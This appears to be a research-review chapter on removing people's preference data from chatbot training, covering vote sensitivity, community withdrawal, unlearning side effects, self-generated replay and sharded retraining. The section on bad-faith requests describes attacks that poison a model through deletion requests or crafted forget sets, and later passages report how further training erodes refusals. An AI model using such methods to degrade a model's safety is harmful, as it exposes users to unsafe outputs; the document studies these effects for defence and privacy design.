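*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of replies. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used in reward training. Removing two specific votes out of 57,477, or 0.003%, changed which chatbot came first. In those votes, the runner-up had lost to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five. MT-bench, which uses carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much less sensitive to deletion, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

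These are worst cases because Huang and colleagues estimated each vote's effect and removed the most influential ones before recalculating the ranking. People who withdraw their data don't select records that way. The study also covers leaderboards, where the top two models may be almost tied, rather than the behavior of trained models. Misranking two good chatbots is harmless, but a trained model could cause harm if a similarly small change led it to help a stalker instead of refusing.

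Deleting some records would improve a reward model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how each of Anthropic's public comparisons affected an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Human reviewers then examined the 100 comparisons estimated to most worsen its performance on a test set favoring concise, helpful replies. They judged 47 mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sorted comparisons by how strongly a group of reward models agreed with the human choice, then trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest-ranked data did worse than guessing, and those trained on data between the 20th and 40th percentiles did about as well as guessing.

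Min and colleagues' method also lets a developer estimate the effect of a deletion in advance. Preparing 100,000 comparisons took them 11 hours, after which the influence calculation took 92 seconds. At that rate, a million comparisons would take about five days to prepare. The estimate covers only the behavior that the test set measures, though. A developer with no test questions about phone tracking wouldn't learn that the model's refusals depended on the 40 rows.

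### When one community leaves

Deletion requests are unlikely to come from a random sample of users. People who told a chatbot about an illness or their immigration status have more reason to delete the conversation than people who asked for a recipe. Requests may also be concentrated in countries with stronger deletion rights, or among members of a campaign group that sends out a template letter.

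Suppose 4,000 comparisons each contain two replies to a joke about immigrants, one that plays along and one that politely declines. Immigrants supplied 1,000 of these comparisons and preferred the polite reply 90% of the time. Everyone else preferred it 40% of the time. Overall, the polite reply won 2,100 of the 4,000 comparisons, or 52.5%. If only immigrants then withdraw data, and they remove 500 typical comparisons, the polite reply wins 1,650 of the remaining 3,500, or 47%, so the majority now favors the reply that plays along. If the 500 withdrawals had instead been spread evenly across all contributors, the polite reply's share would have stayed at 52.5%.

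After some immigrants withdraw their data, those who stay must use a chatbot that reflects their judgments less. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) treat such effects on other people as central to alignment, because developers pool many people's preferences into one model. They also cite earlier findings that RLHF already gives minorities too little weight. The harm to those who stay is a good reason to care who withdraws, but a weak reason to refuse a particular immigrant's request, since nobody has a duty to represent their community in a company's training data.

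Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that deletes individual raters from preference data, retrains the model and compares its behavior. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a study of feedback from many countries, says an ideal experiment would train models on feedback from different subsamples of people. It approximates this by simulating which existing model each subsample would choose.

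Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came closest to testing how deletion changes a model's behavior. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts. They used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, so replacing all the men's ratings with women's changed it about a seventh as much as training did. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' feedback was 0.046.

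A real wave of withdrawals would probably affect average behavior less, because it would remove part of a group instead of replacing it with another. But averages can hide the loss of specific knowledge. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated different pools of raters for AI-generated images. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that other raters had marked safe. More ratings from other people may not make up for this loss. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), some models trained on comments labeled by African American or LGBTQ raters outperformed models trained on larger sets from randomly assigned raters.

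Keeping a community's records doesn't guarantee that a model will reflect that community's views. Elle (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models already fit several demographic groups poorly. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that language models' judgments on three datasets were consistently furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. If gaps like these come from pretraining, feedback may correct them only to a limited extent.

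The obvious way for a developer to notice an uneven withdrawal is to record who its raters are, but that creates more personal data. *BA-DPO* (2026), a method that corrects for individual raters' biases, needs an identifier for each rater and estimates each one's bias. The paper recommends treating both the identifiers and the estimates as personal data. Counting the deleted rows by language and subject is less intrusive and would catch many of the same problems, though it would miss a group whose members ask about the same things as everyone else.

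### Requests made in bad faith

Someone might deliberately use deletion to change a chatbot. If the developer retrains, this person's power is limited, because removing their records can only produce the model that would have existed had they never supplied them. For example, contributing 40 refusals and then deleting them all has no net effect on the model.

Selective deletion is more useful for steering a model. Suppose a user preferred flattering replies in 25 comparisons and blunt ones in 15. By deleting only the 15, they can make it look as if they always preferred flattery and pull the model further toward it. The remaining comparisons are genuine but no longer accurately represent what the user wants. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a more dangerous version, in which an attacker supplies harmful training examples along with others that cancel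 their effect, then asks the developer to delete the second set. A developer that tested the model only before the deletion would miss the problem.

Wojtowicz and colleagues look for ways to combine people's preferences so that nobody can gain by misstating their own. One way is to pick a participant at random and follow that person's preferences throughout. Lying can't help, because a person's answers matter only if they are picked, and then honest answers serve them best. For the same reason, selective deletion wouldn't help either. A company is unlikely to let one random user determine how its chatbot behaves, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions about preferences, a single model can reproduce the average effect of this random selection.

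Approximate unlearning gives an attacker more power than retraining, because it pushes the model away from whatever text is in the forget set. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) examines the case where a developer doesn't check that this text was in the training data, which lets an attacker submit examples designed to make the model less accurate on everything else. When the user from Lyon sends a sentence from the landlord's letter, the developer should therefore use it only to find the stored row, then unlearn the text stored there.

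Checking a deletion request against the training data requires some stored record of that data. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024), the model's owner keeps a table of fingerprints of the training data and rejects any deletion request that doesn't match. A developer could keep such a table after deleting the text, but would still be holding data derived from people's records.

If 500 real contributors withdraw their data in protest at a company's military contracts, they may well want to hurt its chatbot, but each is exercising their own right. The GDPR lets a company refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but the company has to prove that they are. A political motive alone wouldn't meet that standard. The company's best protection is to test the model after a large deletion and before releasing it.

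### What unlearning does to honesty, refusals and bias

The side effects on honesty depend heavily on the method. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) made two models forget facts about public figures, then tested how often the models avoided making things up on unrelated questions. The table shows four of the seven methods they tried. AltPO is one of three methods that teach the model false facts in place of the true ones, and it did the least damage of the three relative to how much the model forgot.

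| | Facts to forget, Llama 3 | Other facts, Llama 3 | Avoids fabrication, Llama 3 | Avoids fabrication, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92.3% | 92.1% | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 46.8% | 79.3% | 65.7% | 77.2% |
| NPO | 35.1% | 73.1% | 66.2% | 79.5% |
| Training on refusals | 51.7% | 74.1% | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| False facts (AltPO) | 28.1% | 52.8% | 45.4% | 56.6% |

On these results, teaching a chatbot a fictional address to stop it giving out the landlord's real one is a bad idea, because training a model on false facts also makes it invent things on other subjects. Ye and colleagues describe the effect of gradient ascent and NPO on fabrication as negligible, which is a little generous, since Llama 3 lost about five points. Both methods also made it lose a good deal of unrelated knowledge. The apparent gain from training on refusals is probably not real, because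 the model had begun to refuse ordinary questions and the test happened to reward this.

Ye and colleagues didn't compare these models with retrained ones. But knowing less about a few celebrities shouldn't make a model less truthful about everything else, so most of the damage probably came from the deletion methods.

Researchers don't appear to have published a test of whether a model refuses fewer harmful requests after a developer unlearns someone's personal data. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, found that making a model unlearn refusals on one subject also reduced its refusals on others, and that retained data only partly restored them. Personal erasure requests don't resemble that intervention, because people ask a developer to remove their own records, not to make its chatbot stop refusing. *A Survey on Unlearning in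 Large Language Models* mentions that unlearning in one language may not carry over to others and may even reinforce harmful content in them, which could matter more for deletion requests.

Standard unlearning tests can miss changes like these. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models forget well-known people. It compared four reward designs on a 3-billion-parameter model, and a common benchmark showed successful forgetting with all four, even though some of the resulting models gave broad, normal answers and others refused almost everything. Unlearning is also hard to measure when a request covers few records. In *RULER* (2026), the standard deviation of one unlearning measure across different choices of records to forget was 0.112 for sets of 12 or fewer records and at most 0.015 for sets of 1,000 or more.

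For bias, the clearest results come from image models. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) made models forget one demographic group and found that errors moved to other groups. Two methods removed the group completely, but they widened a measure of the gap between groups from 0.73 to about 0.96. A third narrowed it to 0.53, but the model still recognized 64% of what it was supposed to forget. One person's deletion request is far less drastic than removing a whole group, though a mass withdrawal by one community would be a little closer. In an older study of small classifiers, *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), deletions spread evenly across the data hardly affected fairness. When deletions were uneven, sharded retraining gave fairer results than the other methods tested.

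### A thousand requests a year

Damage that is tolerable after one deletion request can add up over many. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, reports that each successive request often reduces a model's usefulness by much more than 3%. Even at exactly 3% per request, a model would keep only 54% of its usefulness after 20 requests, and the developer in the example gets 1,000 a year.

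Experiments with older methods support this worry. In *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024), a 2.7-billion-parameter model unlearned 320 pieces of text in ten batches. With a simple method, its average accuracy on classification tasks fell by more than 18%. *MUSE* (2024) split a collection of news text into four parts and found that models tended to get significantly worse with each part they unlearned. *FIT to Forget* (2026) still describes rapid decline as the usual result of repeated unlearning, and also considers the risk of a flood of malicious requests.

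Newer methods do better. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) preserved a model's general ability through three successive deletions, and the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) kept decent performance on the retained data through five rounds of 80 examples each. But each paper tested its own method, and five rounds is far fewer than 1,000. A developer could handle requests quarterly to need only four rounds a year, but each round would then contain about 5,000 comparisons, and *MUSE* also found that larger forget sets do more damage. These experiments mainly measured general ability and knowledge, so they don't show whether refusals or honesty would decline faster.

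*SoK* suggests that developers avoid the accumulation by returning to the original model whenever a new request arrives and unlearning all the records requested so far at once. The developer would then have to keep every record that anyone had ever asked it to delete.

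## Keeping behavior stable without the original records

A developer could avoid most disputes about deletion if it could protect old behavior without storing anyone's records. The most direct way is self-generated replay, in which the model generates examples of its old behavior to train on.

### How self-generated replay works

Before an update, the developer freezes a copy of the current model and samples text from it. The developer then trains the model on the new examples and penalizes it for predicting the sampled text differently from the frozen copy. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forgetting in Language Models*, using the same total loss as ordinary replay, $L(\text{new}) + \lambda L(\text{replay})$, but with samples in place of stored records.

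Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the frozen copy and $\pi$ for the model in training. The penalty is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(x) - \log \pi(x)\big]$$

This penalty averages over text that the old model generates, so it is large when the new model is much less likely to produce text the old one often produced. RLHF uses a similar penalty but averages over the new model's text.

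A developer could also train the model to imitate the samples, using the ordinary next-token loss $-\log \pi(x)$. On average this has the same effect, because rearranging the formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[-\log \pi(x)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi\big) + H(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

The last term, $H(\pi_{\text{old}}) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(x)]$, is the entropy of the frozen copy. This entropy is constant because the copy never changes, so it doesn't affect the gradient.

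Suppose the frozen copy answers the question about the landlord with a caveat 80% of the time and confidently 20% of the time. If an update moves the model to 50% each, the next-token loss is 0.69 and the KL penalty is 0.19. If the model returns to 80% and 20%, the loss falls to 0.50 and the penalty to 0. In both cases the loss exceeds the penalty by 0.50, which is the entropy of the frozen copy's answers.

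The next-token loss is noisier than the KL penalty. A single sample may be the confident reply, and imitating it pushes the model the wrong way. The KL penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, so it depends less on which reply was sampled. The equality also holds only for text sampled from the frozen copy. On text from elsewhere, the KL penalty still trains the model to keep its old predictions, but the next-token loss trains it to write like the new source.

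### What the tests of self-generated replay measured

Marek and colleagues began with a tiny model of 2 million parameters. They taught it four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model completely lost its earlier skills as it learned new ones. It lost none when trained with self-generated replay, which doesn't require the developer to store any examples.

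They then trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general educational text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty kept forgetting lowest, and self-generated text worked as well as the real training text. Imitating the samples was slightly worse. They set $\lambda$ to 10 in these runs, which would correspond to 91% old examples in a simple mixture, far more than the 1% to 25% in most experiments with stored text.

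The test closest to a real chatbot used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Marek and colleagues taught it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. The samples included the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether applied to these samples or to text from the training data of OLMo 3, another open model. Training the model to imitate the OLMo 3 text, however, caused more forgetting than using no replay.

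Public safety datasets may have done so much damage for a similar reason when they replaced the original safety data, since those experiments trained models to imitate the new answers. Instead of training on those answers, a developer could try keeping the public prompts and penalizing changes in the model's own predictions on them.

The Llama result is weak evidence about alignment. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge and didn't check whether the model still refused harmful requests or admitted uncertainty. The samples also resembled web pages rather than conversations, so they constrained the model's refusals only indirectly. The best evidence on safety behavior is still the OLMo 2 experiment. In that experiment, safety examples from the model itself worked at least as well as the originals, but there was little forgetting to prevent.

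Self-generated replay also fails when a model has no spare capacity to learn. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is about 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. They trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens of text, or 17,000 per parameter, and found that it could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English.

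This limit could affect the small, cheap models that many companies offer, since developers train some of these on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. But it is a poor argument for keeping people's records, because a model with no spare capacity can learn more only by losing some of what it has learned, whether developers try to preserve its old behavior with stored records or with a frozen copy of the model.

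### An earlier model as teacher

In on-policy distillation, the frozen model scores the new model's answers instead of writing replay text. The new model answers a prompt, the frozen model computes its own probabilities for each token of that answer, and training moves the new model toward those probabilities.

In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) used on-policy distillation to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model logic, mathematics, coding, safety and instruction following in turn. A separate expert model taught each new subject, while the model's own previous version acted as the teacher for all the earlier ones. Without the previous version as a teacher, the final model averaged 6.2 points lower across 14 tests than a model that learned all five subjects together. Seven reminder steps per earlier subject in every stage recovered 5.8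 of those points. Keeping a snapshot of the model from every stage and using all of them as teachers at the end recovered 5.9, only 0.1 points more.

The method stores the old prompts but no old answers or ratings. Qiu's prompts came from public collections. At a chatbot company, users' prompts contain private material such as the landlord's letter, so a developer that kept the prompts and deleted the ratings would be keeping the more sensitive data. Qiu also describes an earlier experiment that didn't need the old prompts. Training on internal documents lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on a test of instruction following from 85 to 79. Distillation from the model's earlier version on unrelated prompts brought the score back to 83.

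The 14-test average is not a very informative measure of safety. Safety was the fourth of Qiu's five subjects, so only one later stage of training could have weakened it. A model can also have a high average despite a serious safety failure. When Qiu merged the weights of the five experts one stage at a time instead of training, the merged model had a higher average than any of the trained models but gave safe replies to only 19.6% of the prompts in one test of harmful requests.

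Losses can also accumulate with repeated use, because the teacher in each stage passes on only what it has retained. The number of reminder steps grows with the square of the number of stages, from 70 for five stages to 1,330 for twenty.

A developer must also decide how often to replace the teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found that a frozen teacher gave stable training but worse results, because it didn't reflect what the student had learned since. Using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable. A running average of the student's recent weights worked best. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) recommends freezing the teacher and refreshing it periodically. Both papers studied teachers used for learning new skills. A teacher used to protect old behavior needs to be somewhat out of date, but it would also bring back mistakes that the developer has since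 corrected.

### Updates that forget less to begin with

The less an update disturbs old behavior, the less replay the developer needs. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning on a larger model's answers with reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. They trained models on one task at a time and tested them on five others, including two safety tests. Each cell in the table shows the change in accuracy on the new task, then the average change on the other five, in percentage points.

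| New task | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuning | Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

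Reinforcement learning without stored examples caused almost no forgetting in five of the six comparisons. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model learning from its own current output. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference, except when Llama learned to follow instructions. This suggests that developers may not be able to rely on the drift penalty in RLHF to preserve old behavior.

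They also found that fine-tuning a model on samples from its initial version caused severe forgetting. This only seems to contradict the case for self-generated replay. All of those samples were answers to the new task, so they gave the model no practice on the old ones. Generating fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, because those samples stayed close to what the model would currently write.

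In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain the pattern by how far the model moves during training. Many different models can solve a new task equally well, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting point. They measure distance as the KL divergence between the old and new models on prompts from the new task. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. A developer can calculate it without any old data, so it could serve as an early warning after the old records are gone. It isn't fully reliable, since Chen and colleagues found that the relationship didn't always hold in their experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues' language tests covered knowledge, reasoning, coding, instruction following and truthfulness, but not refusals.

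Both studies used reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer could check, such as whether a sum was right. Behavior such as replying tactfully to a grieving user can't be checked that way, so the reward has to come from a reward model or an AI judge. These experiments don't show how much forgetting that would cause.

A developer can also prepare the model in advance. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes RLHF to favor models whose safety reward stays high when later training shifts them. In tests on Mistral and Qwen models, the change preserved more of the safety reward during fine-tuning on a common set of ordinary instructions.

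Freezing layers requires even fewer resources. In the experiments on spurious forgetting, freezing the lowest layers protected refusals against a small attack. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), however, locates refusal behavior largely in the middle layers, in the parts that process one token at a time. Researchers don't appear to have tested whether freezing those parts protects refusals through ordinary updates, or how much new learning it would prevent. Keeping the original weights fixed also doesn't guarantee that a model will retain its behavior. When Marek and colleagues tried LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, their model learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning.

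### Repair with fresh examples

A developer could accept some forgetting and repair it afterward with new examples from people who have agreed to this use. The repair would need few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Training Qiu's safety expert on 1,000 examples raised its average score on the safety tests by 23.8 points.

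Newly written examples don't end deletion requests, because the people who write them can withdraw them too. But if contributors withdraw 2% of a set of 1,000 examples each year, the developer has to replace 20, and it knows what each one was for. It can also ask contributors to invent the situations, so that no real third party, such as a landlord, appears in them.

Training a model on stock refusals is the easiest repair, but it may not last. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, point out that chatbots refuse in a very uniform way. Half of one Llama 3 model's replies to harmful prompts, for example, began with "I cannot provide information". They argue that a model learns a stock refusal as it would any fixed sentence, quickly but with little connection to the request, and that later training easily overwrites it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) adds that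 short template refusals can weaken a model's reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote replies that explain why the particular request is harmful. The effect of training on these replies lasted longer, but still not long enough. With fixed refusals, the share of harmful replies from Mistral 7B rose from 24% after safety training to 87% after further training on ordinary examples. With the explanatory replies, it rose from 11% to 70%. A developer that relies on repair must therefore repeat it after every update and test the model before releasing it.

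The same finding complicates self-generated replay. A developer that samples refusals from its own model will get mostly stock phrases. Phrases like "I can't help with that" are ideal for privacy because they contain no personal information, but they may be the refusals that later training erases most easily.

### Written principles and AI judges

An AI model can choose between two replies in place of a person, following written principles. Suppose one principle is that the chatbot should mention when an answer depends on where the user lives. The developer gives the model this principle and the two drafts to the landlord, the model picks the draft with the caveat, and the choice goes into the same reward model loss or DPO loss as a user's click would. The developer can produce a million such comparisons and replace them at any time. If a model also writes the prompts, the developer doesn't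 need user conversations. In a related approach, the chatbot checks its own draft against the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains on the revision.

Leading developers now describe their training partly in these terms. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, says the later stages of training aimed to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in a published constitution. Anthropic (2026) describes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says reasoning lets its models follow specific guidelines and policies the company has set.

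AI developers still use people's judgments. Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Opus 5, lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, conversations that users rated with the thumbs buttons, and data from employees' use of internal models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, material that OpenAI and its vendors create, and synthetic examples for safety and other purposes. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists both human annotation and synthetic data among Anthropic's sources.

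None of these documents states what share of alignment training data came from people. The two public summaries give only broad ranges for total training data, such as more than 10 trillion tokens of text, nearly all of it for pretraining. An outsider can't tell whether people supplied most of the comparisons used to train Claude Opus 5 or a tiny fraction of them.

A developer that used AI judges for every comparison would still need people to write the principles, decide what to do when principles conflict, and check the judge. Checking means comparing the judge's choices with people's choices on the same replies, so the developer would still hold an evaluation set of human comparisons, though probably thousands rather than a million. The judge may also share blind spots with the model it is judging, and a million AI comparisons wouldn't reveal them.

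### Does a substitute carry deleted records forward?

Suppose the developer deletes the user's 40 comparisons in April and uses self-generated replay for the update in May. The update trains the new model to behave like the frozen copy, which learned from those comparisons. The user could fairly object that the developer deleted the records but is still using them indirectly.

The derivation of the KL penalty supports this objection. The penalty is zero only when the new model's predictions match the frozen copy's, and it applies equally to a general habit, such as adding caveats, and to a memorized address. Marek and colleagues remark that the samples in their toy experiment "look exactly like the training data". That is the aim when the data are addition problems, but it would leak private information if the data included a conversation about a withheld deposit.

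The chance of such a leak depends on how often the model writes the memorized text. If it would produce the landlord's address once in 10 million samples and the developer draws a million, the address has about a 10% chance of appearing. The risk is higher if the developer prompts the model with the marker for a user's turn to get conversations instead of web pages, since researchers have used that prompt to extract alignment data from open models. Comparisons that passed only through a reward model leave very little text to extract, while fine-tuning leaves much more. If the address does appear, the developer has stored a new copy in a file that a search by account won't find.

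The user's votes carry forward differently, through how often a behavior appears across all the samples rather than through any single sample. Suppose their 40 votes raised the chance of a caveat from 80.0% to 80.1%. The samples would then contain caveats 80.1% of the time, and the next model would learn that rate.

This influence doesn't depend on the replay text, because the May update also inherits the January model's weights. Further training might gradually weaken the influence, but replay prevents that, whether it uses stored records or samples. The methods differ in what the developer has to store and in how influence can reach the next model.

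| Method | Old records needed | How deleted records can still have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-generated replay | None | Starting weights and sampled text |
| Earlier model as teacher | Prompts, unless unrelated ones work | Starting weights and the teacher's probabilities |
| Reinforcement learning on new tasks | None | Starting weights, and the reward model if it learned from the records |
| Freezing layers | None | Starting weights, which training can no longer change in the frozen layers |
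| Fresh examples | None | Starting weights |
| AI judges | None | Starting weights, and the judge if it learned from the records |

Training a new model from scratch eliminates the starting weights as a route for deleted data, but leaves the other routes in this table. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, but the company used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of Astra's training data. If one of those models had learned from a record that a user later deleted, some trace of that record could in principle have reached Astra. No published experiment appears to follow a deleted preference record through a model's samples into its successor, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

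All of these methods let a developer delete the stored records, but none removes the records' influence on the model, and most are designed to preserve the behavior that influence helped to produce. They give users what they want if the worry is leaks, snooping employees or court orders, but not if they want their votes to stop influencing the chatbot.

### Filtering the samples or correcting the model first

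A developer could filter the samples before training on them. *ThinkSafe* (2026) does this for safety. A frozen copy of the model answers harmful and harmless prompts, a separate guard model checks the answers, and the developer trains only on those that pass. A privacy filter would look for names, addresses and near copies of deleted rows. It would need the rows or their fingerprints to recognize such copies, so the developer should generate and check the samples before deleting anything.

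Filtering can catch the landlord's address, but not a vote. The choice of loss also affects privacy. Suppose a sample about deposits gets as far as "the landlord lives at" and continues with an invented street, so it passes the filter. Under the KL penalty, the new model still learns the frozen copy's probability for the real street, because the penalty compares every possible next token. If the new model is instead trained to imitate the filtered text, it learns only from the words that passed the filter. This loss is noisier but safer for privacy, and Marek and colleagues' results suggest that it causes only a little more forgetting if the samples come from the model itself.

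Correcting the frozen model before sampling from it is a more complete solution. If the developer repeats preference training without the 40 comparisons, the new frozen copy never learns from them, so its samples and probabilities can't pass on their influence. If the developer uses approximate unlearning instead, the samples will carry any remaining influence and any damage from the unlearning, such as a greater tendency to invent facts.

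To repeat preference training without one person's comparisons, the developer needs everyone else's. Once it has switched to self-generated replay and deleted the whole archive, it can no longer do this for anyone, and later models in that line retain the influence of every past contributor. A developer could limit the problem by training a replacement before deleting the archive, starting from a checkpoint that predates any preference training and using new, consented comparisons and AI judgments. The AI judge would have to be a model that never learned from the old comparisons, which rules out the developer's current chatbot.

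### Can a developer still say it needs the originals?

Storing personal data fails the necessity test for legitimate interest if a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. If self-generated text keeps a model as honest and as safe as the original comparisons do, a developer in the EU will struggle to defend storing a million people's choices and conversations for replay. The developer might still need some of the records to retrain a reward model or test a new one, but it would have to justify keeping them for those purposes alone.

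If the samples contain the landlord's address, they are personal data too, and the developer needs a legal ground to store them. A filtered set would still be much less intrusive than the original conversations.

The developer's best reply is that nobody has shown the substitutes to be equivalent for safety behavior. Marek and colleagues tested knowledge, not safety behavior, and used a model far smaller than a leading chatbot. Qiu's safety results cover only one later stage of training. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals fade easily and that adding safety data doesn't reliably preserve them. Some developers with access to both original and substitute data use both. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and trained on a mix of text that Nemotron had generated and part of Nemotron's original, publicly available post-training data.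 If a company deleted its archive because of a Verilog experiment and then released a chatbot that helped stalkers, it would struggle to justify the deletion.

That reply is reasonable for now, but it is a better argument for keeping the archive until a scheduled test is done than for keeping it for five years as a precaution. The evidence that original preference records work better is just as thin. Under the GDPR, the developer has to show that it needs the data, and only the developer can run the comparison. The result may also differ by subject. If the samples preserved refusals but not careful answers about tenancy law, the developer would have a case for keeping the 50 comparisons on tenancy law, but not the other 999,950.

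## Training a model so that one person's data can be removed

Self-generated replay lets a developer delete stored records, but those records still influence the model, and only retraining reliably removes that influence. A developer that expects deletion requests can organize training from the start so that retraining takes less computation. It can also limit how much one person's data affects the model, or confine a group's data to a part of the model that it can switch off.

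### Splitting the reward model by person

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a design called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each one and combines the models' outputs. To remove a person's data, the developer retrains only the model for the shard that contained it.

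Suppose the developer splits its 1,000,000 comparisons into 20 shards and trains a reward model on each. Each shard holds about 50,000 comparisons by 2,500 people, and a reply's score is the average of the 20 models' scores. If all the comparisons from the user with 40 are in the same shard, removing them means retraining only one reward model, on 5% of the data. If the developer had assigned those comparisons to shards at random, it would have to retrain 17 of the 20 models on average.

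Slicing reduces the amount of retraining a little more. The developer feeds each shard to its model in stages and saves a copy of the weights before each stage, so it can restart from the last copy saved before training on the user's data. According to Bourtoule and colleagues' formula, 20 slices would cut the average computation for one deletion from 5% of a full training run to 3.4%. For reward models with 7 billion weights, the 400 saved copies would take up about 5.6 terabytes of storage, which is cheap compared with computing time.

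The savings disappear when many people leave. If $K$ people withdraw and each is equally likely to be in any of $S$ shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}$$

With 20 shards, the expected share that must be retrained is 5% after one request and 64% after 20. After 100 requests, the chance that a given shard is still untouched is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stopped saving time once there were more than about three requests per shard, or 60 requests in this example. They expected requests to be rare, citing a rate of around one per million records, whereas the developer in the example loses 2% of its contributors each year.

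At 1,000 requests a year, handling each one separately would take as much computation as 50 full training runs. Monthly batches of about 83 requests would require retraining nearly every shard each time, which adds up to 11.8 full runs a year, compared with 12 for a single unsharded reward model. Sharding therefore helps a developer that gets few requests or must act on each one within days, but it saves almost no computation for one that gets this many and can wait a month.

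Using more shards would reduce the computation needed to retrain after a deletion but leave each model with less training data. In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests on simple tasks, accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points with more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by about 12 to 16 points, depending on how they combined the models. On a smaller image task with ten shards, starting from a pretrained model reduced the drop in top-guess accuracy to about 4 points. Reward models also start from a pretrained model, so they may lose less accuracy than the ImageNet result suggests, but none of these tests involved preference data.

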